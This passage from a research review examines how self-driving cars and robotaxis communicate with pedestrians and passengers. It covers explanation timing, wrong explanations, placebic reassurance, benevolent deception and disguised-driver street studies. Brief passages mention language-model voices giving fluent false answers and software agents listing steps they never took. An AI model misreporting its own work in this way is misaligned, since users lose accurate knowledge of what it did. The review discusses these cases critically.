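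*w* is also uncertain. It may be lower on the street, where people can hear the car, or higher after months without an error. In a study by Faas and colleagues (2020), which Hensch and colleagues cite, trust in a working signal rose steadily over three sessions in three weeks. Stepping out also does not always lead to a collision, because a real car, unlike the virtual car in Leeds, may detect the pedestrian and brake.

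To estimate *q*, operators need to count signals that were correct for one person and wrong for another. A log of technical faults would miss these signals, which on a busy street are probably much more common than faults. Ben's case is also less dangerous than the one in Leeds because the car has already stopped, so the two cases need different values of *w*.

There is still little research on these questions. The 2026 review by Tran and colleagues covers 620 publications and lists 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust, only two of them from the first half of 2025. It lists 13 on addressing particular people and 43 on situations with several pedestrians or vehicles. Participants in Leeds and in the experiments by Holländer and colleagues and Hensch and colleagues had at most about an hour to get used to the signal.

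## Experiments with passengers: what to explain, when, and what errors do

A wrong signal on the outside of a car can lead a pedestrian into the road. A wrong explanation inside the car is less dangerous because passengers usually stay in their seats regardless, but it can change how anxious they feel and whether they book again. Passengers also have more time than pedestrians, so a car can tell them why it is acting as well as what it will do next.

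### From drivers to passengers

In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a driving simulator or watches a film shot from inside a car. The car responds to events such as a jaywalker or a closed road, while a voice or a dashboard display explains what the car is doing. The researchers vary the messages and keep the driving as similar as they can. After each ride, the participant rates their trust, anxiety, sense of safety and mental effort.

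The early studies tested people who were driving. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre simulated course in a car that could brake by itself in an emergency. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and others heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") or nothing.

Drivers accepted the system more when the message included the reason. Those who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst. They ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. But drivers who heard the combined message had the most negative feelings. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the job to the car, and that the longer message was too much to process while steering.

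The finding about road edges has no equivalent in a robotaxi, where the passenger does not steer. The overload may not carry over either. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car and told them not to take over. The car's messages also combined an action with a reason, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." Mental workload was no higher with these messages than without them. However, the experiment did not test the reason alone, so it cannot show whether passengers would have preferred a shorter message.

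### Seven seconds before, or just after

Du and colleagues mainly wanted to know when a car should explain its actions. Each participant took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. On one drive the car explained its actions seven seconds in advance, and on another it did so within a second afterwards. On a third it announced its plan and asked for permission, and on the remaining drive it said nothing.

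Participants gave the highest trust ratings when the explanation came before the action. Explaining afterwards did not raise trust above the level with no explanation. This may account for some of the disagreement among earlier studies, since those that found a benefit had mostly explained actions in advance.

But the drives also contained different events, which may account for some of the difference in trust. The early explanations were about an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while one of the late ones was about a truck that had stopped abruptly.

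Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings, and participants considered the car that asked less intelligent than the one that only explained its plan in advance. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they ranked these two about equally. Passengers may like having a veto even if it makes them doubt the car's abilities. A veto would be strange to offer in a robotaxi, because a passenger who has been reading a book isn't prepared to decide whether the car should change lanes.

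None of the messages affected anxiety. A related experiment that Koo and colleagues published in 2016 found that early explanations made people less anxious, but those people were driving. Du and colleagues suggest that their participants had less to worry about because they weren't driving. Their average anxiety was only 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left little room for an explanation to lower it. A nervous passenger on a real freeway might benefit more.

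A car can give seven seconds' notice of a planned detour, but not of braking for a child who runs into the road. It can realistically explain sudden events only afterwards, or not at all. The respect argument is a reason to explain them, even if the explanation does not increase trust.

### Spoken reasons and Apollo Go

Yuan (2025) used Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, as a case study in *Exploring the Role of Predictability in Fostering Passenger Trust in Autonomous Ride-Hailing*. The 19 participants, aged 18 to 34, sat in a stationary simulator with a tablet as the car's central screen. They tried a stylised map seen from above, a more realistic view of the road ahead, and the same road view with spoken messages such as "Turning left to avoid pedestrians".

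Average mental demand was 3.95 on an 11-point scale with the map, 5.63 with the silent road view and 3.53 with the road view and speech. The silent road view therefore increased mental load, although Yuan concludes the opposite. Speech clearly helped people who had the road view, but it may only have made up for a more demanding display, since demand with speech was not much lower than with the map.

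Yuan argues that passengers trust a car more when they can predict its behaviour. In interviews, participants said the spoken messages helped them anticipate the car's next move. The argument is plausible, but the questionnaire measured mental demand, performance and ease of learning, not trust.

### How much should a blind passenger hear?

A blind passenger cannot look out of the window to see why the car has stopped, so sound has to convey much more. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) compared three amounts of audio information. Of the 35 participants, 12 had visual impairments, ranging from moderate impairment to blindness. Everyone experienced three six-minute videos of the same ride through a fictional city and its outskirts, in a car without a steering wheel.

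- With low information, the car gave only sounds that the researchers classed as relevant to safety, such as those for the start and end of the trip.
- With medium information, it also announced manoeuvres and changes to the route. At an accident site, for instance, it explained that it was waiting for the oncoming lane to clear.
- With high information, it also pointed out sights and described the surroundings at the destination.

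Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with low information, 3.97 with medium and 3.94 with high. The rise from low to medium was large enough to be convincing even in such a small group, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the rise differed between blind or partially sighted people and the others. How safe people felt also seemed to depend on the amount of information, but the researchers found no reliable difference between any two levels.

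The two groups differed in how practical they found the system to use. Medium information raised practicality ratings more for participants with visual impairments than for sighted participants. With high information, sighted participants' ratings did not improve further, and ratings from participants with visual impairments fell somewhat.

Colley and colleagues conclude that passengers reach saturation at the medium level. This reasonably describes the average ratings, but it is not a reasonable limit on what a car should tell blind passengers. The high level added two very different kinds of message. One announced a statue of Albert Einstein, and another told passengers at the final stop what was around the car and on which side they could get out. A sighted person can see the truck parked in front and the benches by the road, but a blind person may need the message to leave the car safely.

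The comments support treating these messages separately. One participant with a visual impairment wanted to switch off "the sightseeing stuff". A blind participant valued the description of the final stop and asked for more information, including the car's speed and how much of the journey was complete. On average, participants with visual impairments rated the usefulness of information about unforeseen events at 4.42 out of 5 and information about sights at 3.33. Their ratings of information about the surroundings averaged 3.50 but varied widely, perhaps because some of them could see the surroundings and others could not.

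The experiment also cannot show which of the additions at the medium level raised trust, because announcements of manoeuvres and route changes always came together. The data may also be older than the publication date suggests. One survey question asked whether autonomous driving would become a reality in the next ten years, "by 2031", so the survey probably dates from around 2021. People who have taken robotaxis since then may want to hear less about ordinary turns.

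### Showing what the car has detected

Many displays for passengers show the cars and people that the software has detected, usually so that passengers can check that the car has detected what they can see. In the audio experiment, a dashboard map showed pedestrians as green dots and other vehicles as cyan rectangles. Colley and other researchers had earlier tested displays that highlighted detected pedestrians and predicted what they would do.

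This kind of display can also make passengers more anxious. A sighted participant in the audio experiment said that sounds for detected pedestrians made them feel less safe, because whenever a sound did not come promptly, they worried that the car had missed someone. Once a car announces what it detects, passengers will also interpret its silence. Designers can reduce this problem by having the car announce only actions, such as braking for a pedestrian, so that silence means its plan has not changed.

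Displays can also show how uncertain the software's detections are. Researchers have proposed this to calibrate trust, and it often helped in studies with drivers and operators. Colley and colleagues left uncertainty out of their design because people with disabilities are neither able nor allowed to take over. No robotaxi passenger can take over, but one who learns that heavy rain is making the car's lane detection less certain can still end the trip early. A constantly changing percentage beside every pedestrian would be much less useful because passengers could not act on it.

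Another way to avoid a stream of messages is to let passengers ask. *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a view from above, a map and text with a voice powered by a large language model. The voice is silent during steady driving, announces ordinary turns, and adds a reason when the car does something sudden. Passengers can also ask it questions such as "Where are we now?"

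Luo and colleagues report that average trust rose by more than 8 per cent, and by about 30 per cent in ordinary driving conditions. The largest gain came when the voice had least to explain, so the screen may have contributed much of it. A language model can give a fluent answer that is false, and a passenger who is not looking at the road may not notice.

### Vague, specific and mistaken

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether passengers still welcome detailed explanations when these reveal the car's mistakes. In a virtual reality headset, 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes and could not take over from the car.

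On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague. Bicycles, motorbikes and vans were all "vehicles", and a red light was only a "traffic sign". The other two rides had specific explanations, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". On one of these two rides, 1 of 22 messages was wrong, and on the other, 12 of 24 were. Typical mistakes were calling a car a van, or a green traffic light "switched off". The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

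| Explanations | Felt safety (1 to 7) | Anxiety (1 to 7) | Wish to take over (1 to 7) | Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

When the specific explanations were nearly all correct, people felt about as safe and as anxious as with vague ones. The paper's abstract links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, but the average safety ratings of 4.89 and 4.93 do not support this. Frequent errors had a much clearer effect, raising anxiety by more than a point and lowering felt safety by about as much, compared with the ride that had only one error. One participant who heard about a cyclist but saw a pedestrian reported being slightly anxious and wanting to take over, but still feeling safe.

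Specific explanations may also increase the wish to take over even when they are correct. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) found a reliable difference between the vague ride and the nearly correct one. Its participants and averages match those in the 2024 paper, and the two appear to describe the same experiment, so this result does not independently confirm the 2024 one.

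Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers who understood the car's reasons could compare them with what they would have done, and one participant gave this explanation. Robotaxi passengers can't act on a wish to take over. Woods and Sarter described the same frustration in pilots who could see an automated system's plan but not direct it. This is a fairly weak reason to keep explanations vague, though, because the average wish to take over was still below the middle of the scale, and a passenger who dislikes how a car drives can reasonably choose another service.

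### Good driving with a bad explanation

The three rides in the 2024 experiment followed different routes. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) controlled the driving more tightly by showing people the same drive with different explanations. The 232 participants, mostly young adults in the United States, watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine situations in three versions, with explanations in both speech and text.

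If the car was braking for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave the wrong reason by naming a cyclist instead. In the worst version, the action was wrong as well: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." The researchers removed three situations from the analysis because the driving in them was imperfect.

| Average rating or choice | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
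|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

When explanations were wrong, people disliked them and also had much less confidence in the driving, even though the driving had not changed. Among messages that named a wrong action, those describing a move that would have caused a crash lowered confidence by about another half point. People apparently judged a message partly by what would have happened if the car had done what the message described.

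Participants' trust in automated cars in general was much the same after the experiment as before, but they felt they understood less about why such cars make decisions.

The design probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Participants saw the same drive with accurate and with wrong explanations, which made the mistakes easy to notice, and they had nothing to do but watch. Kaufman and colleagues report that people rated the accuracy of explanations as more important than the car's driving ability when deciding whether to rely on it, but acknowledge that the experiment had drawn attention to the explanations. Because every version included an explanation, the results show that a wrong explanation is worse than a right one, but not whether it is worse than no explanation, which is the comparison that matters to an operator whose explanations are often wrong.

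### Should a car hide its mistakes?

These experiments suggest that information doesn't always calm people. Specific messages let passengers notice when the car misidentifies something, and those who notice become more worried. Vague messages avoid this worry because they give passengers less to check.

Passengers can learn less about a car's accuracy from vague messages than from specific ones. Suppose a passenger thinks it equally likely that the car misidentifies 5 per cent or 50 per cent of the objects it detects, that errors are independent, and that the passenger can check each message by looking out of the window. The chance of three correct specific messages in a row is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, at the lower error rate and 0.5³, or about 13 per cent, at the higher one. Three correct messages therefore move the odds from even to about 7 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the vague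 messages are correct at both rates, because "vehicle" covers nearly everything on wheels, the odds stay even after any number of them.

Whether the extra worry is justified depends on how the explanations relate to the driving. In both experiments, the researchers put the mistakes in the messages but kept them from affecting how the car drove. Participants who became more anxious were therefore wrong about the simulated car, but their inference was sensible. On a real road, a car that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may also wrongly predict how fast that person will move. A car that detects a green light as switched off has a fault that any passenger would want to know about.

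A wrong explanation is much weaker evidence of poor driving if a separate program writes the explanations after the driving software has decided what to do. A poor choice of words may then have nothing to do with how well the car detects its surroundings. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators to reassure passengers that the car can still drive well when its explanation is wrong, but they warn that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Such an indicator would be informative only if the operator had evidence that errors in the explanations do not predict errors in the driving.

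A message can be honest without identifying everything the car detects. If the software has reliably detected a person but cannot determine whether they are on a bicycle, the message can be "Braking for someone crossing", which is true either way and tells the passenger nearly everything they need. An operator should not use vague wording to hide frequent failures, but it can keep the messages short if it publishes how often the software makes such mistakes.

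Nobody tested error rates between 1 in 22 and 12 in 24, so an operator cannot use these results to set an acceptable error rate. The kind of error probably matters as much as the number. Calling a car a van is a trivial error, but a vehicle that announces a right turn while going straight could make a passenger shout or reach for the door.

### What counts as feeling unsafe

Nearly all these results depend on what people say about their feelings. Passengers fill in questionnaires after the ride, when they may have forgotten a bad moment, and some are reluctant to admit they were frightened. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of fear that they can detect without asking.

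Facial expressions were a poor guide to whether passengers felt unsafe. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a simulator that moved like a real car. It drove either calmly or more abruptly towards a stop sign, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Participants turned a knob throughout the ride to show how comfortable they were.

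The knob recorded clear drops in comfort during cornering and braking. The car moved the same way with and without the pedestrian. Adding the pedestrian made no reliable difference when the car drove calmly, but roughly doubled the drop when it drove abruptly. Comfort usually recovered once the car had stopped. Some participants said that seeing it brake in good time for the pedestrian increased their trust, so passengers can evidently learn a good deal from the driving itself.

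The researchers then ran facial-recognition software on video of the most uncomfortable condition. Of the 24 people whose faces they could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Among the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised, but fear was never the dominant expression. The software is known to confuse fear with sadness or surprise, but the researchers also watched the recordings and found no obvious reactions it had missed. A robotaxi company that used cabin cameras to find frightened passengers would probably overlook most of them and might classify some as happy.

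Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, distinguished abrupt from calm driving. It also responds to motion sickness and mental effort, so a high reading does not show that someone feels unsafe. Adding skin conductance to a model that predicted comfort from the car's movements raised accuracy only from 62.9 to 65.1 per cent and slightly increased the average error. In the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, people's anxiety was not related to where they looked or how quickly their gaze moved, and was weakly related to their use of a button they could press during the ride. For now, asking people remains the best method, preferably during the ride as well as afterwards.

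Even a perfect measure of fear would not show whether an explanation had informed passengers. In most of these experiments the car always drove well, so any message that raised trust looked like a success, even if it would have raised trust just as much in a dangerous car. Colley and colleagues used a questionnaire about awareness of the situation, but they note that scores tend to rise simply because people receive more information. They recommend questions whose answers researchers can check. An experimenter could pause the ride, ask passengers what the car will do next and how long it will wait, and compare their answers with what happens. Repeating this with cars that drive well and cars that drive badly would show whether an explanation helps passengers tell them apart.

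## Experiments on reassurance that carries no information

Several of the passenger experiments compared a silent car with one that explained its actions. If people trust the explaining car more, they may have learned something from the explanation or simply liked getting one. To separate these effects, researchers add a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but contains nothing the listener did not already know. The name comes from the placebo, the dummy pill in a drug trial.

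### "Because I have to make copies"

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

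People who paid attention to the content should have treated the empty reason like no reason, while people who responded out of habit to anything that sounded like a reason should have treated it like the real one. The table shows how many let the experimenter go first.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

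The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Popular accounts often leave out the result for big favours and call "because" a magic word.

Even the first result is shaky. The statistician Gelman (2024) calculates in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* that the 33-point gap for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, and points out that the researchers could have made many other comparisons. In Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), a partial replication at copying machines, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Two further studies in the paper also failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

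If these findings hold, an empty reason might satisfy a robotaxi rider during a 30-second pause but not one stranded on an elevated road, who needs calming much more.

### Empty explanations of an algorithm

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although she disliked salad.

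One group of ten people got no explanations. A second group got placebic explanations, which carry no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group read how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and saw how certain its recommendations were.

The median rating for "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with placebic (empty) explanations and 5 with real ones. Placebic explanations also made people feel that they understood how the app processed the data, with a median rating of 4 in both groups given explanations and 3 in the group given none. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

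These groups are very small. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen salad anyway, random assignment would have put all four in the same group about 9 per cent of the time. One placebic text also contained some information. It promised the best result from the recommended meal, which is a reason to choose salad, and the group without explanations apparently never read it.

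A larger experiment measured what people had learned as well as how they felt. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave 189 people in the United States ten practice problems about the best age to claim Social Security, the state pension. After each answer, everyone saw the correct age. One group also read a useful explanation, and another read a placebic one. Everyone then solved ten more problems without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

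People found the useful and placebic explanations equally satisfying. But those who had read useful explanations made smaller errors on the second set of problems than those who had read placebic ones, and they earned higher bonuses than both the placebic group and a group that had read no explanations. The placebic group did no better than the group that had read none. Satisfaction ratings alone would have given a designer no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

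Giving people an explanation is not always enough to increase their trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest, and showed them an AI system's predictions. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Similarly, in the simulator experiment by Du and colleagues, late explanations did not raise trust.

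### Watching a service work

A rider waiting for help has time to look at a screen. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) studied what people think of a service that shows its work while they wait. They had people search for flights on an imitation travel website that gave everyone the same results. Some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the airline sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it had found.

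In the first experiment, with 266 participants, people rated the service at 5.36 out of 7 when it displayed its work and 4.96 when it showed only a progress bar. In the second, people tried one site that answered instantly and another that made them wait. When the wait was 60 seconds, 63 per cent preferred the slow site if it displayed its work, compared with 23 per cent if it showed only a progress bar.

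To test whether the display raised ratings by informing people how much the service was doing, Buell and Norton showed some people a list of about 100 sites in advance and then only a progress bar for 30 seconds. These people thought the service had searched 53 sites on average, while people who watched the live display thought it had searched 28. But the people who saw the list rated the service 4.49, compared with 5.13 for the live display and 3.82 for the bar alone. The list thus raised ratings about half as much as the live display did. Buell and Norton attribute the display's effect to gratitude for visible effort.

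In another experiment, the service supposedly searched either three sites or 36, and the number made no reliable difference to ratings. But the display raised ratings by about 0.7 points with 36 sites and 0.2 with three, so people may be more sensitive to the amount of work than Buell and Norton suggest. With 116 participants, the experiment was too small to settle this.

Visible effort lowered ratings when the result was poor. An imitation dating site searched for 15 seconds before returning a profile with either an attractive or an unattractive photo. Displaying the search raised the average rating from 3.05 to 4.06 when the photo was attractive, but lowered it from 3.23 to 2.47 when the photo was unattractive. A robotaxi rider who is still stuck after watching "Contacting our team" and "Checking routes" for ten minutes may similarly think worse of the operator than one who saw a plain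 notice.

None of these experiments shows that a display calms frightened people. People on the travel site hardly felt uneasy, averaging between 1.5 and 1.7 out of 7 whether they saw the display or only the bar.

### Newer AI systems

Recent experiments have also found that explanations can gain people's trust without improving their understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials, on 213 participants. Explanations in pictures, rules and ordinary language all raised overall trust scores, but participants did not rate the system as more understandable or predictable. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people who relied on an AI's explanation trusted deliberately misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones.

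Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested fluent explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models standing in for human judges in all five tasks. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, but they increased confidence, and a placebic control suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. When the inputs were unlike the forecasting model's training data, the explanations made unreliable forecasts harder to spot. The results are only weak evidence about how people would respond, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiment with people.

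Software agents that list their steps as they work, such as "Searching flights" and "Comparing prices", resemble Buell and Norton's travel site. Users may like such a list even if it describes steps the agent never took. The list gives useful information if it helps users notice when the agent is about to make a mistake.

### Benevolent deception and dead buttons

Designers sometimes mislead users for what they consider the users' own good. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define benevolent deception as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". Malevolent deception benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes some of the cases between and around these two:

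- When early electronic telephone exchanges made a switching error, they connected the caller to a wrong number instead of reporting the fault. Most callers assumed that they had misdialled.
- When Netflix's servers fail, the service replaces personal recommendations with a list of popular films.
- Signs at amusement parks overstate how long visitors will have to queue.
- Experimental rehabilitation robots under-report how much force a patient is using, which encourages the patient to push harder.

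*Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars* adds the artificial waits in TurboTax, a program for preparing tax returns.

These deceptions are not equally benevolent. The patient recovers faster, but the telephone caller takes the blame for the company's mistake and has no reason to complain. Because the definition allows the developer to benefit too, developers can easily convince themselves that a convenient deception is also kind. A robotaxi screen that reads "Taking a short break" during a software fault would deceive passengers much as the telephone exchange deceived callers.

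Buttons that do nothing are the best-known example. Prindle Institute (2016), citing the New York Times, reports that New York City had deactivated most of its pedestrian crossing buttons, more than 2,500 of them, as computers took over the timing of the lights, but had left up the signs telling people to press them.

A crossing button that does nothing is fairly harmless. Pedestrians are wrong about what controls the light, but the walk signal still shows them when to cross. A robotaxi help button that did nothing would be far worse, because a rider might wait for an answer instead of dialling 911.

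Dummy controls may not even provide much comfort. Vaccaro and colleagues found that a "popularity" slider raised people's satisfaction with a Twitter feed by about one point on a seven-point scale, even when it only shuffled the posts. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later tested this with 762 people, who browsed a feed for a minute with a working slider, a dummy slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control.

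The largest difference in satisfaction between any two conditions was only about 0.13 points. About three in ten people who had a slider used it. Using the dummy slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, which were closer to the original design, found a similarly small effect.

### A prediction test

The prediction questions that most of the passenger experiments lacked would let a designer test a message. If people's predictions improve, the message informs them. If only their comfort ratings rise, it just reassures them. For a robotaxi that has stopped, the test could work as follows:

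1. Collect recordings of real stops, including long waits and breakdowns.
2. Replay them in a simulator to three randomly chosen groups. One sees the message, another sees a placebic message of similar length and tone, and the third sees nothing.
3. Pause each recording and ask people how comfortable they feel, then how likely the car is to move within two minutes.
4. Compare their predictions with what happened.

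The second group follows a suggestion by Eiband and colleagues, who recommend a placebic baseline so that researchers can attribute any improvement beyond it to the content. Comfort is measured before prediction because earlier research reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues found that people rate their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

The breakdowns are essential because every kind of explanation seems to work well when a system is nearly perfect, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out.

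The Brier score is a standard way to grade such predictions:

> score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the car moves within two minutes and 0 otherwise. Perfect predictions score 0, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 stops end within two minutes and the other 20 last until staff arrive. A rider who knows only these figures should answer "80 per cent" every time, for a score of 0.16. The table applies the test to three possible messages.

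| Message | When it appears | Prediction score | Likely effect on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relax. We're taking care of everything." | At every stop | 0.16 at best | Rises |
| An animation: "Checking cameras", "Comparing routes" | At every stop | 0.16 at best | Rises, then falls if the car stays stuck |
| "This car can't continue. Staff are driving to you. This usually takes 25 minutes." | At 18 of the 20 long stops and 4 of the 80 short ones | 0.05 at best | Falls for riders who see it |

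The first two messages appear at every stop, whatever the cause, so they cannot improve predictions, but they can make them worse. If "Relax" makes riders 95 per cent sure that the car will soon move, their score rises to 0.18. The animation could pass the test if each line showed a real stage of the work and some stages usually meant a longer wait.

The third message passes even though riders may dislike it. Only four of the 22 riders who see it (18 per cent) will move within two minutes, compared with 76 of the 78 who do not see it (97 per cent). Riders who know about the message therefore also learn something when it does not appear, which may reassure them.

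These scores assume that riders know how often each message appears and draw the right conclusion. Real riders will do worse, so the designer needs to run the experiment instead of only calculating the result.

The test does not cover every message worth giving. A complaints number does not help anyone predict the car's next move, and a true reason that the operator gives out of respect may not either. Designers also have to ask about something that matters to the person, which for a pedestrian might be whether the car will stay still for the next five seconds.

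### When comfort is enough

This test arguably undervalues comfort. Fear is unpleasant whether or not it is justified, and if riders can do nothing about a stop, an accurate forecast of a long wait may only make them feel worse. Many people accept a similar argument in medicine. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76 per cent of participants considered a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 per cent thought placebos were never acceptable.

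The argument holds when the truth would not change what the person does and the comfort does not leave them with a false belief they may later rely on. Suppose a robotaxi is driving normally through rain on a freeway, miles from the next exit, and the rider is frightened. A soothing voice does no harm as long as the operator has no evidence that the rain is making the car unsafe.

Pacific Standard describes a more difficult case, a fake bus stop outside a care home in Düsseldorf. Residents with dementia who wander off trying to get home sit there to wait, and after a while someone gently invites them back inside. The deception keeps them safe because someone comes. Likewise, when a robotaxi tells passengers "Help is on the way", someone has to come.

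Robotaxi riders are seldom completely helpless for long. They have choices to make during a stop, and even on the freeway they can end the trip at the next exit. Pedestrians can nearly always wait on the kerb, so the argument does not support a purely reassuring signal on the outside of a car.

Operators can also comfort riders without deceiving them. Hsu and colleagues note that placebos can have medical benefits even when patients know what they are taking. Similarly, a robotaxi could play quiet music or connect the rider to a friendly member of staff while the screen shows an accurate wait estimate of 25 minutes.

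## Studies on real streets: disguised cars, trials and observed robotaxis

Researchers have looked at how people behave on ordinary streets by hiding human drivers, fitting signals to test cars, and studying videos of automated cars in traffic.

### A driver dressed as a car seat

The best-known disguise comes from Stanford University, where Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) dressed a driver as an empty car seat for *Ghost Driver*. They used a hidden driver because California then required a person in the driver's seat of every self-driving car. The driver looked out through black fabric in the headrest and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car also had dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

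A coordinator with a radio timed the car to reach a campus crosswalk just as a pedestrian did. The team also drove it round a traffic circle that many cyclists used. Cameras recorded 67 people, 30 of whom gave interviews afterwards. Twenty-four of the 30 had noticed that there was no driver, and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

Nearly everyone crossed in front of the car in the usual way. Only two people clearly avoided the car by walking round it, both on a day when the hidden driver drove jerkily on purpose. Of the 22 people who answered a question about their expectations, 19 said the car had done what they expected. Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that most pedestrians may not need special lights or a robotic face to replace the driver's gaze, since they already cope when they cannot see a driver, such as at night.

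This is good evidence that an empty driver's seat does not stop people from crossing. It is weaker evidence about harder situations, because pedestrians had the right of way at the crosswalk and the car was leaving a parking lot. People on a Silicon Valley campus may also be unusually comfortable with new technology.

Later disguised-car studies found much the same. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, drove a car with no external signal through everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it. In the Netherlands, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) found that 130 pedestrians did behave somewhat differently around a hidden-driver car. For example, groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone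 did, while people walking alone looked longer at a normal car.

### One misunderstanding, move by move

On the jerky day at Stanford, the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly moved off again just as a pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers wanted to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably. One participant described what this was like from the kerb:

1. The car stops at the crosswalk. The pedestrian waits "to see what it's going to do".
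2. The car stays where it is, so the pedestrian starts to cross.
3. The car begins to move. The pedestrian stops and waits.

After the third move, the pedestrian can't tell whether the car has detected them, and waiting may only prolong the confusion if the car is waiting too. In the videos, people in this position slowed down, searched repeatedly for a driver, and watched the car's movements for clues.

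The problem began at the second move, when the pedestrian treated a stationary car as if it were yielding. A signal that the car was about to pull away would have helped if it had come on before the car started moving, but a sign reading "Stopped" would not have helped, even though it would have been true.

A perception cue, such as a light that marks the pedestrian's position, might also have been useful here, although participants in some experiments ranked it low. If a real car's software lost track of the pedestrian, the light would go out, which could warn them not to step into the road. The pedestrian would have to be watching the light and know what it meant when it went out.

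### Testing signals on passers-by

*Did It See Me?* (Clamann, 2017) reports a street test of a van with a display on the front. One version advised people whether to walk, and another gave information about the vehicle. Of the pedestrians questioned, 76 per cent said they had seen the display, but only 12 per cent said they had used it to decide when to cross. When asked what they had mainly relied on, 56 per cent named the vehicle's distance, 46 per cent its speed and 4 per cent the display (some gave more than one answer).

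Size is one practical difficulty. According to Clamann, letters need to be six inches tall for people to read them from 100 feet, which makes the words "Safe to Cross" 47 inches wide. Clamann adds that a moving display would need to be larger still. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 100 feet in a little over two seconds.

Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, ran a bigger test at the University of Nottingham. A disguised Nissan drove a circuit with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point, and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. It had one of three displays or none:

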